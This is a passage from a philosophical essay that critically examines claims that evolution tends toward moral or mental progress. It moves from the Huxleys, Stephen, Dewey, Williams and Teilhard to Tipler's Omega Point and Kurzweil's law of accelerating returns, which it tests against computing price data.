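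Huxley had already conceded in a note to the lecture that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of evolution, just as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. In the Prolegomena he added that when a man pulls at both ends of a string to break it, his arms work against each other although both draw their energy from the same source. In his account of how morality evolved, families that stayed together longer had more members to defend them, and orderly, loyal tribes outlasted their rivals. Sympathy arose from people's tendency to imitate each other's feelings, and conscience grew out of sympathy and the fear of other people's opinion.

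This account shows that Huxley overstated his case in the lecture when he wrote that virtuous conduct is "in all respects" opposed to what succeeds in the struggle for existence. A parent who feeds a child, for example, acts well and also leaves descendants.

The critic and philosopher Leslie Stephen argued in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893) that the struggle for existence has always involved alliances as well as conflict. A bird that deserts her nest avoids many dangers, but if all birds did so there would soon be no birds. Human beings have extended such alliances from the family to the nation, and sympathy now leads them to do deliberately what instinct once made their ancestors do. Societies whose members are just and trust one another are better organised, and so more likely to prevail. He concluded that morality is a development of the cosmic process rather than a revolt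 against it.

If moral conduct always raised fitness, that would be real support for the claim that evolution tends toward higher value. But Stephen ruled out exceptions by asking how any quality that weakened a race could properly be called moral. This makes morality match survival by definition, the kind of move Moore criticised. Elsewhere Stephen assumed that the preservation of the fittest was "surely a good thing".

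His own examples suggest a standard other than survival. He defended caring for a delicate child who might turn out to be a Newton or a Keats but would leave no descendants, because he valued the discoveries or the poems. He also asked whether it was not better for America to hold twenty million "civilised whites" than a million of its native people, though he called the conquerors' methods detestable and thought the settlers would have prevailed without brutality. But the brutality succeeded, and a standard based on survival gives little reason to condemn it.

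The American philosopher John Dewey gave a subtler reply in his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898). He observed that a gardener uses some parts of nature, such as water and sunlight, to control others, and never works against nature as a whole. He also argued that fitness is relative to the entire environment, which for human beings includes laws, customs and other people's expectations. A person who is fit for society can live with others, so ferocity that helped an ape would be a handicap in a city. People do not need to destroy their old impulses, since they can redirect them to new ends.

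Dewey showed that humanity need not fight the cosmos, but he did not show that the fittest are the best. If fitness depends on the society, a slave-owning society will favour people who can own slaves without discomfort. Dewey also held that the fit must be able to adjust when conditions change, but people can also adjust to cruel institutions.

Evolution can produce good conduct, and Huxley agreed that it had. But he had already argued that it had produced immoral feelings too, so that the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Seth defended him, arguing that how a tendency arose and whether it is right are separate questions. If having evolved were a reason to approve of generosity, it would also be a reason to approve of cruelty.

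### Williams's harsher verdict

In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists explained much animal cooperation by its effect on the spread of genes. William Hamilton's rule of 1964 is that selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of expected offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related, which for full siblings is one half. Selection can therefore favour an animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sibling has three more, since ½ × 3 is greater than 1. For a stranger *r* is about zero, so selection will not favour helping, however much the recipient benefits, unless the helper receives something in return.

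George C. Williams, an American biologist who had helped develop this view of selection, applied it to Huxley's argument in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective* (1988). He thought Huxley had been too lenient in describing nature as morally indifferent, and called it immoral. He considered helping relatives a form of nepotism. Male langur monkeys that take over a group often kill its infants, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. Williams reversed the naturalistic fallacy, arguing that what is the case in the biological world normally ought not to be. He regarded human morality as an accidental product of a process that usually works against it.

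Stephen had already given one answer in his reply to Huxley, where he argued that a wolf without malice is not cruel and that a process without knowledge or intentions cannot be immoral. This corrects Williams's wording but leaves most of his case unchanged, because the infants die whether or not anyone is to blame.

Michael Ruse, who replied to Williams, has long argued that selection made people cooperate by giving them sincere moral feelings. A mother's love can be wholehearted even if the genes that contribute to it spread by helping copies of themselves. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), accused both Huxley and Williams of treating morality as a veneer over a brutal nature. He pointed out that chimpanzees console the losers of fights, so sympathy is probably older than humanity.

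De Waal's evidence makes it less likely that morality is an accident, though his case from chimpanzees is mixed, since they also kill members of neighbouring groups. Moore's argument applies to Williams as much as to Spencer, because "evolved" means neither "good" nor "bad". Parental care evolved, and few people would condemn it. Williams's word "normally" allows for such exceptions, but he needed a moral standard from outside natural selection to identify them.

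## Julian Huxley and Teilhard de Chardin on the rise of mind

Julian Huxley agreed with his grandfather T. H. Huxley that natural selection has no aim and does not guarantee progress. But he thought that life had progressed, and that a biologist could say in what respect without relying on moral opinions. In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), he complained that the idea of progress had been unfairly neglected. The subtitle became the usual name for the union of genetics with natural selection, so this defence of progress came from within mainstream evolutionary biology.

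In 1959 Huxley wrote an admiring introduction to the English edition of a book by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that evolution was leading to God. Both men saw the growth of mind as the main line of evolution, but they disagreed about whether anything guarantees that this growth will continue.

### Control and independence

The last chapter of *Evolution* begins with the case against progress. A tapeworm is as well adapted to its surroundings as a bird, so it is unclear why a biologist should call the bird higher. The lamp shell *Lingula* has stayed the same for hundreds of millions of years, and parasites such as *Sacculina* have lost most of their organs. Huxley replied that these cases refute only the idea that progress is universal and compulsory, which he did not believe. He pointed out that the car was an advance even though carts are still more convenient for some purposes.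 He proposed to measure progress by the most capable organisms alive in each period, so the trend he claimed is in the highest level of capability.

To find out what had risen, Huxley examined what palaeontologists call dominant groups, which branch into many forms while their rivals dwindle or die out. In the sea, trilobites gave way to sea scorpions, then to armoured jawless vertebrates, and then to true fish. On land, amphibians gave way to reptiles and reptiles to mammals, until human beings became dominant late in the Ice Age. Huxley found two kinds of features that set the later groups apart from the earlier ones. Some give an animal more control over its environment, such as faster movement, sharper senses, a larger brain and hands. Others make it less dependent on a stable environment. The blood of simple sea animals is as salty as the water around them and changes with it, whereas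 the higher fish keep their blood's salt level nearly constant. Birds and mammals also keep a constant body temperature, and the shelled egg freed reptiles from having to breed in water. Huxley concluded that progress is a rise in the upper level of "control over and independence of the environment".

Herring (2018), in *Great is Darwin and Bergson his poet*, traces this idea to Huxley's first book, published in 1912, where he measured progress by independence of the environment and acknowledged a large debt to Bergson. By 1942 Huxley thought natural selection could explain progress without a vital impulse, because animals with more control or independence had an advantage over their rivals.

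Huxley distinguished progress from specialisation, which improves an animal for one way of life but makes it less suited to others. A horse's legs and teeth suit running and grazing so well that its descendants are unlikely to do anything very different. New dominant groups, he observed, normally descend from relatively unspecialised members of an older one. However, the distinction depends on hindsight. Lungs let animals live on land and wings let them fly, yet Huxley counted only lungs as progress, because air-breathing animals went on to evolve warm blood and large brains, while wings had kept birds from advancing further. He acknowledged that a biologist must judge by final results. By that rule, nobody watching the first animals crawl ashore could have known whether they were progressing, and it is still too early to know whether human intelligence is progress or an unusually successful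 specialisation.

### The single thread

Huxley also argued that, among the animals that have existed, only one line could have reached speech and conceptual thought. An animal needs many cells and a blood system to grow large. Insects breathe through fine tubes that keep them small, and molluscs never advanced far outside the water. A brain works most steadily at a constant temperature, which leaves birds and mammals, but birds had turned their forelimbs into wings. Most mammals had specialised, but life in the trees gave primates hands and made sight their leading sense. One line of primates then came down to the ground, where intelligence was more useful. Its members bore one infant at a time, which made a long childhood of learning possible.

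Huxley thought that every evolutionary line except the human one was a blind alley. In his view, insects had stopped advancing early in the Cenozoic, the era that began when the dinosaurs died out. Birds had stopped in the Miocene, and other mammals in the Pliocene, a few million years ago. He wrote that progress now "hangs on but a single thread", the human line, and he considered it extremely improbable that even the apes would take the same step if humanity died out.

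Huxley now seems to have ruled out some of these groups too confidently. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools with their beaks, so a lack of hands does not rule out all technical skill. His evidence was that the other groups had not produced conceptual thought, which does not show that they could not have.

Huxley's history also fits poorly with the claim that selection has a general tendency to produce minds like ours. If it did, several lineages should have been developing such minds, but in his account selection closed off all except one. He also accepted that a change in climate had helped mammals replace the reptiles. Geologists now attribute the extinction of the dinosaurs mainly to an asteroid. Mammals had lived beside dinosaurs for more than a hundred million years, so their all-round efficiency was apparently not enough to displace them. Selection may explain every step that led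 to human beings even if the whole sequence depended on luck.

### Whether the criterion was chosen to favour humans

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane doubted that progress was a scientific idea. In *The Causes of Evolution*, Haldane (1932) admitted using the word but thought it reflected "a tendency of man to pat himself on the back". Huxley quoted the passage and replied that human beings do have more control over nature than any monkey and live more independently of their surroundings. He added that even a philosophical tapeworm would have to admit that it was a degenerate blind alley.

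This reply shows that the ranking is factual once everyone accepts the criterion. But Haldane's complaint was about the choice of criterion, and Huxley's treatment of a rival criterion suggests that Haldane was right. The archaeologist Gordon Childe had proposed measuring human progress by population growth. Huxley objected that biological facts ruled this out, since there are probably more houseflies than people, and more bacteria of a single species than of any animal. But those facts count against Childe's measure only if we have already decided that people rank above houseflies.

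The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson compared several possible criteria of progress in *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949), including dominance, the invasion of new environments, complexity and control over the environment. Different lineages ranked highest on different criteria, and progress was not universal by any of them. He also doubted that dominant groups formed a single succession. Fish still dominate the water and insects still flourish on land, so mammals did not displace them. Simpson did not object to a human standard of progress as long as people recognised that it was human.

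Francisco Ayala placed such standards outside science but proposed one of his own, the ability to obtain and process information about the environment. By this standard animals outrank plants, and human beings come first. But one could just as objectively rank organisms by their ability to build their bodies from inorganic materials, and then plants and many bacteria would outrank every animal. This is also a problem for Huxley's word "independence", since a plant can live on sunlight, air, water and minerals, while a human being depends on other organisms for food.

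Huxley's trend is still real. The most capable animals alive today have far more control over their surroundings than the most capable animals of the Cambrian period had. But to call that trend progress, one has to judge that such control is worth having.

### How progress acquired a purpose

Huxley partly accepted this. He held that before humans appeared, progress was a biological fact without moral content. Because humans can form values, the definition of progress had to include them from then on. "True human progress" consisted in richer aesthetic, intellectual and spiritual experience, and control over the environment became merely a means to it. He also rejected the idea that evolution gives humans a goal. "Purposes in life are made, not found", he wrote, and further progress would depend on deliberate work and planning.

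So far this is compatible with Moore's argument that "more evolved" does not mean "better". But Huxley also argued that the past direction of evolution could help people choose their purpose. He said that if they did not continue the trends toward control, independence, knowledge and intensity of feeling, they would be no more in the main line of progress than a sea urchin. It is not obvious why anyone should want to be in the main line. A society that gave up some of its power over nature to live more happily would not have made a biological mistake. Huxley needed human values to show which trends deserve to continue, and once he had those values, the history of life added little support for his choice.

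Julian Huxley expected the most important genetic changes of the near future to come from improving the human brain. He wrote that it would matter greatly if breeding could raise the average person to the present level of the best-endowed one in ten thousand, or even one in a thousand. He discussed a proposal that a few highly endowed men should father the whole next generation, which he thought might make it possible to develop castes with altruistic instincts. His grandfather's doubt that anyone is wise enough to select human beings applies here. Julian did not say who would choose, and in the same chapter he admitted that humanity was far from agreeing on a purpose.

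Huxley put more weight on education and social conditions in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). In its opening essay, "Transhumanism", he wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. He described humanity as "managing director of the biggest business of all", the business of evolution, appointed without being asked and responsible for realising human possibilities as fully as it could. Huxley believed that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacities, and he wanted better teaching, more beautiful towns and slower population growth. He suggested that people could learn mystical ecstasy by technique, as they learn tennis. He used "transhumanism" to name the belief in "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

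Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found that Huxley first used the word "transhumanism" publicly in a lecture in April 1951 and treated it as more or less interchangeable with his older term, "evolutionary humanism".

Huxley's version of the projection claim was conditional. In 1942 he wrote that progress might continue but was not inevitable, and in 1957 that the human species could transcend itself "if it wishes". He was sometimes more confident than this position allows. In the 1957 essay he predicted that once people know what they could become, their discontent will be unpleasant at first but beneficial in the end, and he gave no reason why it could not end badly.

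### Teilhard's inner side of matter

Teilhard thought evolution already had a destination. He wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, around 1938–40, but the Catholic Church would not let him publish his ideas, and the book came out in French only after his death in 1955. In it, Teilhard de Chardin (1959) asked readers to treat the work as a scientific treatise and not as metaphysics or theology.

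Teilhard started from the fact that people have a conscious inner life as well as a body that others can observe. He also held that whatever appears late in evolution must have existed earlier in some fainter form. He inferred that all matter, down to single molecules, has at least a trace of inner life. He called this inner life the "within" of things, and everything that science ordinarily studies the "without".

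Teilhard then divided energy into two kinds. Tangential energy links a thing to others on its own level, and is roughly the energy physicists measure. Radial energy draws it toward greater complexity and a more unified inner life. Gentner, in *The Scientific Basis of Some Concepts of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, explains why Teilhard wanted radial energy. Physicists hold that the total energy of a closed system stays constant while its entropy, or disorder, increases, so the universe must eventually run down. Teilhard found this disheartening. He described radial energy as increasing when it draws things together, and then drawing them together more strongly. He thought this let evolution keep rising while the physical universe declined.

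Teilhard accepted that mutation and selection occur, but did not believe they could have taken life so far on their own. He described evolution as groping, or "directed chance", an idea that revived orthogenesis in a new form.

Teilhard held that consciousness rises with complexity. He could not observe the inner life of other species, so he judged it by their nervous systems, and he took the growth of brains, which had gone furthest in primates, as proof that evolution has a direction. He compared the origin of reflection, a consciousness aware of itself, to water coming to the boil. The mental temperature of life had been rising for more than 500 million years when a slight further change in an ape-like ancestor produced reflection. He thought reflecting minds then formed a layer of thought around the Earth, the noosphere, as living things had earlier formed the biosphere.

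Earlier groups of animals had branched apart, but Teilhard expected human beings to converge. They had filled a round planet and could no longer spread apart, and trade, science and communication were bringing their minds closer together. He believed that matter had become more conscious whenever it became more united, so he expected the union of all minds to produce a supreme consciousness, which he called the Omega point. Teilhard de Chardin (1941), in *The Atomism of Spirit*, had already traced this progression from subatomic particles through living cells to Omega. He reasoned that Omega must be personal if it was to unite persons without dissolving them, and that it must already exist because it was drawing them toward it. He expected spirit eventually to free itself from matter and outlive the Earth. He identified Omega with the Christian God.

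### Where love comes in

Teilhard's account of evolution up to the convergence of minds contains no value claim. It implies that more complex creatures are more conscious, but a more conscious creature may also suffer more, as T. H. Huxley thought civilised people did. Teilhard introduces a value claim when he identifies radial energy with love. If the attraction between atoms is already a faint form of love, then whatever draws the world together is good, and its final union is the greatest good. Without this identification, a union of minds might as easily be a tyranny. But chemists can explain why atoms bond without appealing to love.

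In an appendix on evil, Teilhard treated disorder, decay, loneliness and the pains of growth as by-products of evolution. He also considered the possibility that evil would keep growing alongside good until the end, and that part of humanity would refuse to join Omega.

Teilhard was surer that mind itself would survive. He believed that people would stop working for progress if they thought it would end in total death, and that a universe which had produced thought must therefore offer it an escape from that death. He wrote that the best guarantee that a thing will happen is that "it appears to us as vitally necessary", but people can vitally need something and still not get it.

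### Medawar's review

The best-known attack on Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man* is a 1961 review of the same title by the British biologist Peter Medawar, who had shared a Nobel Prize the year before for his work on immunity. Medawar called most of the book nonsense. His review is very funny and often unfair, but several of its arguments are serious.

Medawar accused Teilhard of cheating with words. In physics, "energy" is a measurable quantity that obeys known equations. Teilhard used the word as a metaphor, along with "force", "tension" and "dimension", as if it kept its scientific authority. He described consciousness as a form of energy in some passages, and in others as a dimension, something with mass, or something made of particles. Nobody could use these descriptions to calculate or predict anything, though readers may feel they have learned a law of nature.

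Medawar found the same fault in Teilhard's treatment of complexity. Teilhard claimed that complexity increases in geometrical progression from single-celled organisms to higher animals. A geometrical progression multiplies by a fixed factor at each step, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, so it applies only to a quantity with a unit, and complexity has none. Teilhard also described the first cells as already infinitely complex, which Medawar remarked left little room for improvement. Biologists now have numerical measures of complexity, but Teilhard would still have had to say which one he meant.

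Medawar also objected to how Teilhard chose his evidence. Plants make up most of the living matter on Earth, but Teilhard set them aside because they have no nervous system in which to follow the growth of mind. Insects made him uneasy because they have nervous systems but have not become steadily brainier. Medawar summarized Teilhard's position as saying that the trend toward larger brains occurs in every line of evolution "except only in those in which it does not occur". This is the most damaging objection, because the claim that evolution has a main direction depends on that choice of evidence. Gentner similarly lists other trends that one could pick instead, such as greater mass, better eyesight or skill in flight, and adds that a killer whale's brain is four times the size of a human one.

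Medawar dismissed as confused the idea that evolution defies the second law of thermodynamics, the law of increasing entropy, but he did not explain why. Gentner explains that an organism can become more ordered because it takes in food or sunlight and increases the disorder of its surroundings by more than it reduces its own. If living things could break the second law, they should be able to extract useful energy from the heat around them, but no animal can live for long in a warm room without food.

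Medawar tried to make sense of radial energy by suggesting that Teilhard might have meant information. A fertilised human egg is higher than a bacterium in the sense that it contains more complicated genetic instructions. But instructions need not be conscious, so this reading leaves out consciousness, which mattered most to Teilhard. The amount of genetic material also does not rank organisms neatly from lower to higher, since the South American lungfish has about thirty times as much DNA as a human, most of it repetitive.

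### What his defenders could keep

Julian Huxley admired Teilhard's general vision but could not accept its Christian conclusion. Medawar replied that reconciling Christianity with evolution was the whole purpose of Teilhard's book. Huxley's enthusiasm is easier to understand because he already believed much of the rest. Dunér shows that Huxley had written about evolutionary progress and about mind as a new phase of evolution decades before he met Teilhard in 1946. He borrowed some of Teilhard's vocabulary, including "noosphere", but his transhumanism did not come from Teilhard.

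Teilhard is best defended by giving up his claim to have written a scientific treatise. Simpson, who knew him, thought he was a Christian mystic first and a scientist second. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who shared much of Teilhard's outlook, also considered that outlook religious in origin. Gentner rejected most of the physics but called the book the work of "a poet and visionary of the first rank". Teilhard was addressing a real problem. In a sentence that Sherman quotes in *An Ever Diverse Pair*, Teilhard looked forward to a physics that would include "man in his wholeness", with a mind as well as a body.

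As philosophy, Teilhard's "within" is a form of panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have some kind of experience. The usual objection is that wholes often have properties their parts lack, as water is liquid although no single molecule is. Panpsychists such as the philosopher Galen Strawson answer that the movement of molecules explains liquidity, but that nobody has explained how feeling could arise from matter that has none. Philosophers still dispute this, and the strange sentences Medawar quoted from Teilhard don't settle it.

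Even if panpsychism is true, it does not support evolutionary progressivism. Every molecule in a barnacle or a rock might have a trace of experience without any tendency to join a larger mind. Radial energy, which Teilhard needed to explain such a tendency, is the part of his system with the least evidence. On the religious reading, his confidence in a good outcome rests on faith in God, and evolution is only God's means of bringing that outcome about.

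### Omega without the Church

Organised transhumanism began to form in the 1970s. Dunér describes its central idea as using science and technology to improve the human condition fundamentally, perhaps until people become something more than human. He notes that transhumanists seldom discuss Huxley at length. They share his belief that human beings can now direct their own evolution, though they usually want individuals rather than the state to choose the changes. Others, including Kurzweil, were closer to Teilhard in expecting mind to spread through the universe, though Kurzweil thought machines would play the main role.

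The American physicist Frank Tipler took the idea and name of the Omega point from Teilhard and tried to derive it from physics. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he assumed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse. By then, he supposed, intelligent machines descended from human technology would have spread throughout the universe and could steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. This would make the sky hotter in some directions than in others, and the machines could use the temperature difference to power their computations.

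Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The number of bits that the machines can process is therefore at most ∫ *dE*/(*kT* ln 2), where *E* is the energy available to them. The temperature rises during a collapse, which increases the energy needed per bit, but Tipler calculated that the available energy would rise faster, so the total number of bits would have no limit. A computer that completes each step in half the remaining time can fit infinitely many steps into a finite time, and a mind running on it would experience a life without end.

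Tipler called the final limit of this process the Omega Point and identified it with God. He predicted that the machines would run exact simulations of everyone who had ever lived, which he regarded as the resurrection of the dead. The cosmologist George Ellis called the book pseudoscience in his *Nature* review.

Tipler's physics at least replaces radial energy with measurable quantities, but it gives no reason to expect a good outcome. The last minds could use unlimited computing power to torment the dead as well as to comfort them. Tipler had to argue separately that these minds would be benevolent, partly because resurrecting everyone would take almost none of their resources. That would remove one reason to refuse, but they would still have to care about the dead.

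In 1998, two teams of astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which makes a collapse much less likely. Tipler replied that future life would halt the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter. He argued that life must do this because the laws of physics are consistent only if life survives to the end.

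## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and later arguments for machine successors

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for early machines that recognised print and speech, also expects intelligence to spread through the universe, but he bases this on trends in technology. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology continues biological evolution by faster means, and that both speed up for the same reason. Other writers who welcome machines as humanity's successors also think evolution is passing from organisms to machines, though they defend this view differently.

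### The law and the six epochs

Kurzweil's mechanism is positive feedback. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which the next stage uses to advance faster. DNA, for example, gave organisms a reliable record of designs that had worked, so further experiments could build on them. Kurzweil concluded that evolutionary progress grows exponentially, multiplying by a fixed factor in each period. He added a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises.

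Kurzweil accepted that progress in any particular technique follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technique nears its limits. In a shorter statement of the law, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he gave the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers kept shrinking in the 1950s until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, portable radios with transistors were already on sale. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technique to advance computing since the 1890 census, and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. On his account, the successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth.

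Spencer had also thought that complexity grows faster where there is more of it. Kurzweil's version is better because it explains how gains accumulate. A burning candle has many effects but leaves little behind, whereas a computer company keeps its designs and uses its computers to design the next ones.

The mechanism is much clearer in technology than in biology. An engineer can use a fast computer to design a faster one, but an animal cannot use its brain to design better offspring. A few biological innovations, such as DNA, improved how evolution works, but others slowed it down. Many bacteria can reproduce within an hour, while humans take about 25 years, so selection acts on far fewer generations in the more complex species.

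In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs, each with a new way of storing and processing information, and each making the next possible. The first is physics and chemistry, where atoms and molecules hold information in their structure. In the second, life records it in DNA. In the third, animals process it in brains, and in the fourth, humans build technology. The fifth epoch begins when people merge with their machines, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns matter everywhere into something that computes. Kurzweil called the start of the fifth epoch the Singularity and dated it to 2045. He described it as a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow. His trend claim covers the first four epochs, and his projection claim covers the last two.

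Kurzweil also concluded that there are probably no other technological civilisations and that humanity is in the lead, which fits badly with a general law of evolution. He reasoned that within a few centuries of a species having computers, its machines should be expanding at close to the speed of light, and astronomers see no sign of such machines. But if evolution generally accelerates toward technology, it is odd that only one planet among so many has produced a technological civilisation. Kurzweil agreed that this was very unlikely, and answered that people would not be here to notice if it had not happened on Earth. That answer does not explain why evolution failed to do the same on all the other planets.

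### The equations

Kurzweil put the argument into mathematical form in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Let *V* be the computing speed that a unit of money buys, *W* the stock of knowledge about designing computers, and *t* time. The simple version has three steps:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *c*₁*W*.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: *dW/dt* = *c*₂*V*.
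3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *dW/dt* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge then grows in proportion to its own size, so *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start.

This is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then let the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, grow exponentially as well, so that *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources times computing power. Writing *k* for *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃, the equation becomes *dW/dt* = *k*e^(*c*₄*t*)*W*. Dividing both sides by *W* and adding up the growth from time 0 to time *t* gives ln(*W*/*W*₀) = (*k*/*c*₄)(e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1), and therefore

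*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*c*₄)(e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The 2001 essay has a formula with *t*² in the exponent, which grows faster than an ordinary exponential but more slowly than a double one. If *k* is 0.1 and *c*₄ is 0.05 a year, resources double about every 14 years, and knowledge grows about 31-fold in 20 years and 350,000-fold in 40. If resources stayed constant, knowledge would grow about 7-fold and 55-fold over the same periods.

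The algebra is sound, but the result depends heavily on Kurzweil's assumption in the second step that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Discoveries might instead get harder as the easy ones run out. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of *W*, then with constant resources and the same starting rate of 0.1, it would increase only 9-fold in 40 years. If the rate were proportional to *W*², knowledge would become infinite after ten years. The appendix includes equations with this kind of explosive growth, but Kurzweil thought infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Only measurement can decide which equation is right. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.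 If so, much of the growth in resources went into sustaining ordinary exponential growth rather than producing double exponential growth.

### How the forecast has turned out

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the prices and speeds of twentieth-century computers. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his formula is

*S* = 10^[6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00].

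Kurzweil's projection reaches 10¹⁶ around 2023. He chose that milestone because he took it to be the capacity of a human brain, though the number is uncertain. His 2001 estimate was twice as high, and the appendix puts a detailed simulation of every neuron at about 10¹⁹. *Singularity missed* (2024) questions how anyone arrives at such equivalences between computers and the brains of various animals. Kurzweil argued that even a large error would shift his dates by only a few years, because growth is so fast.

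The forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023 was too high by a factor of between 12 and 200, depending on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card released in late 2022, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, or about 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. For the card's least precise AI arithmetic, Nvidia advertises 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. Its $1,999 successor, launched in 2025, still offered less than 2 × 10¹⁵ for $1,000 by the most generous count.

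Computing hardware had already fallen short of Kurzweil's formula by 2015. Grace (2015), for the research project AI Impacts, estimated that hardware cost about $3 for a billion operations a second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹¹ operations a second, roughly a hundredth of what the formula gives for that year.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that a dollar, after inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. His formula implies an increase of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In 2005 he believed that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was still shrinking. By 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months and described the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. So the first feedback loop has held up well,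 but the second has not made computing cheaper at an ever faster rate. At one doubling every sixteen months, it takes nearly nine years to make up a hundredfold shortfall.

Kurzweil kept the six epochs, the date of 2045, and his 1999 prediction that by 2029 a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by exchanging text. This prediction has held up much better than the one about prices. He noted that a 2018 survey of AI experts had put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, but that by May 2022 forecasters on Metaculus agreed with him on 2029, and later moved as early as 2026. AI companies improved their algorithms and spent billions of dollars on hardware rather than waiting until $1,000 could buy a brain's worth of computing. Although Kurzweil was wrong about the price, he was partly right about the cause, because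 his model included growing expenditure.

### Whether the milestones were picked to fit

Data on the price of computing cover little more than a century. To show that evolution has been accelerating for billions of years, Kurzweil drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". For each event, it plots how long ago the event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. The interval between the origin of life and complex cells is two billion years, while that between the personal computer and the World Wide Web is fourteen years.

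Such a line is easy to produce by accident. Suppose someone lists events from 1,000 million, 100 million, 10 million and 1 million years ago. The gaps between them are 900 million, 90 million and 9 million years, and on Kurzweil's chart they would form a straight line. People know and care more about the recent past, so they tend to choose events in roughly this way. The biologist P. Z. Myers also objected that Kurzweil's biological milestones are simply the branches that lead to humans. A list of the branches that lead to cattle, such as the first mammals, hoofed mammals and ruminants, would also appear to show evolution accelerating.

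The journalist Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), extended the line to the present and found that the Singularity should arrive immediately, not in 40 years. Kurzweil replied by e-mail that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that a forecast needs a linear time axis. He was right, but this also means that the chart does not show how long remains until the Singularity. Kevin Kelly, on his website The Technium, pointed out that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was happening then. The horizontal axis measures time back from the day someone draws the chart, so the line always points to that day.

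Kurzweil had anticipated the charge that he picked the events himself. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected these data, explained in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) why they are weaker evidence than they seem. Of his fourteen lists, one consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, so he supplied them. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the Internet with its original dates.

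That still leaves twelve lists by other people, so Kurzweil did not invent the pattern. But even fully independent authors would share a bias toward recent and human events, because they are all humans living now. Although change has surely been faster since the Industrial Revolution than in the Stone Age, the lists cannot establish that the same law held for the billions of years before there were people.

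Modis (2012) also attacked the projection claim. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argued that all natural growth follows S-curves, and that a chain of small S-curves forms a large one with its own ceiling. Kurzweil agreed that matter and energy set a limit, but thought it at least a century away. Exponential growth must end somewhere, but Modis's own examples show how hard it is to locate the ceiling in advance. He used American oil production as a model S-curve, but a few years later shale drilling had raised annual output to a record high. He expected Internet use outside America and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within about ten years, but it is now far higher. He also thought the overall rate of change was about to decline, which recent progress in AI makes hard to believe.

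### Order, love and God

Near the end of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the purpose of life is to evolve, and that evolution moves toward greater knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. Since people think of God as having all of these without limit, he concluded that evolution "moves inexorably toward our conception of God", though it never arrives. He therefore regarded freeing the mind from its biological limits as a spiritual quest. Teilhard had reached a similar conclusion with his Omega point. Kurzweil added that he based his forecasts on economics, not destiny, which he called an observation about the result.

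Kurzweil's law says that "order" grows exponentially. He defined order as how well information fits a purpose, "which in evolution is survival", and distinguished it from quantity and complexity. Doubling a file of radiation measurements adds data but no order, and a simpler scientific theory may have more order than the complicated ones it replaces. The purpose can be anything. In a program that evolves stock market strategies, he noted, it is making money.

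By this definition, the instructions in the DNA of *Sacculina*, the parasite that becomes a sac of eggs inside a crab, have a great deal of order. They fit their purpose very well, and that fit doesn't require beauty or love.

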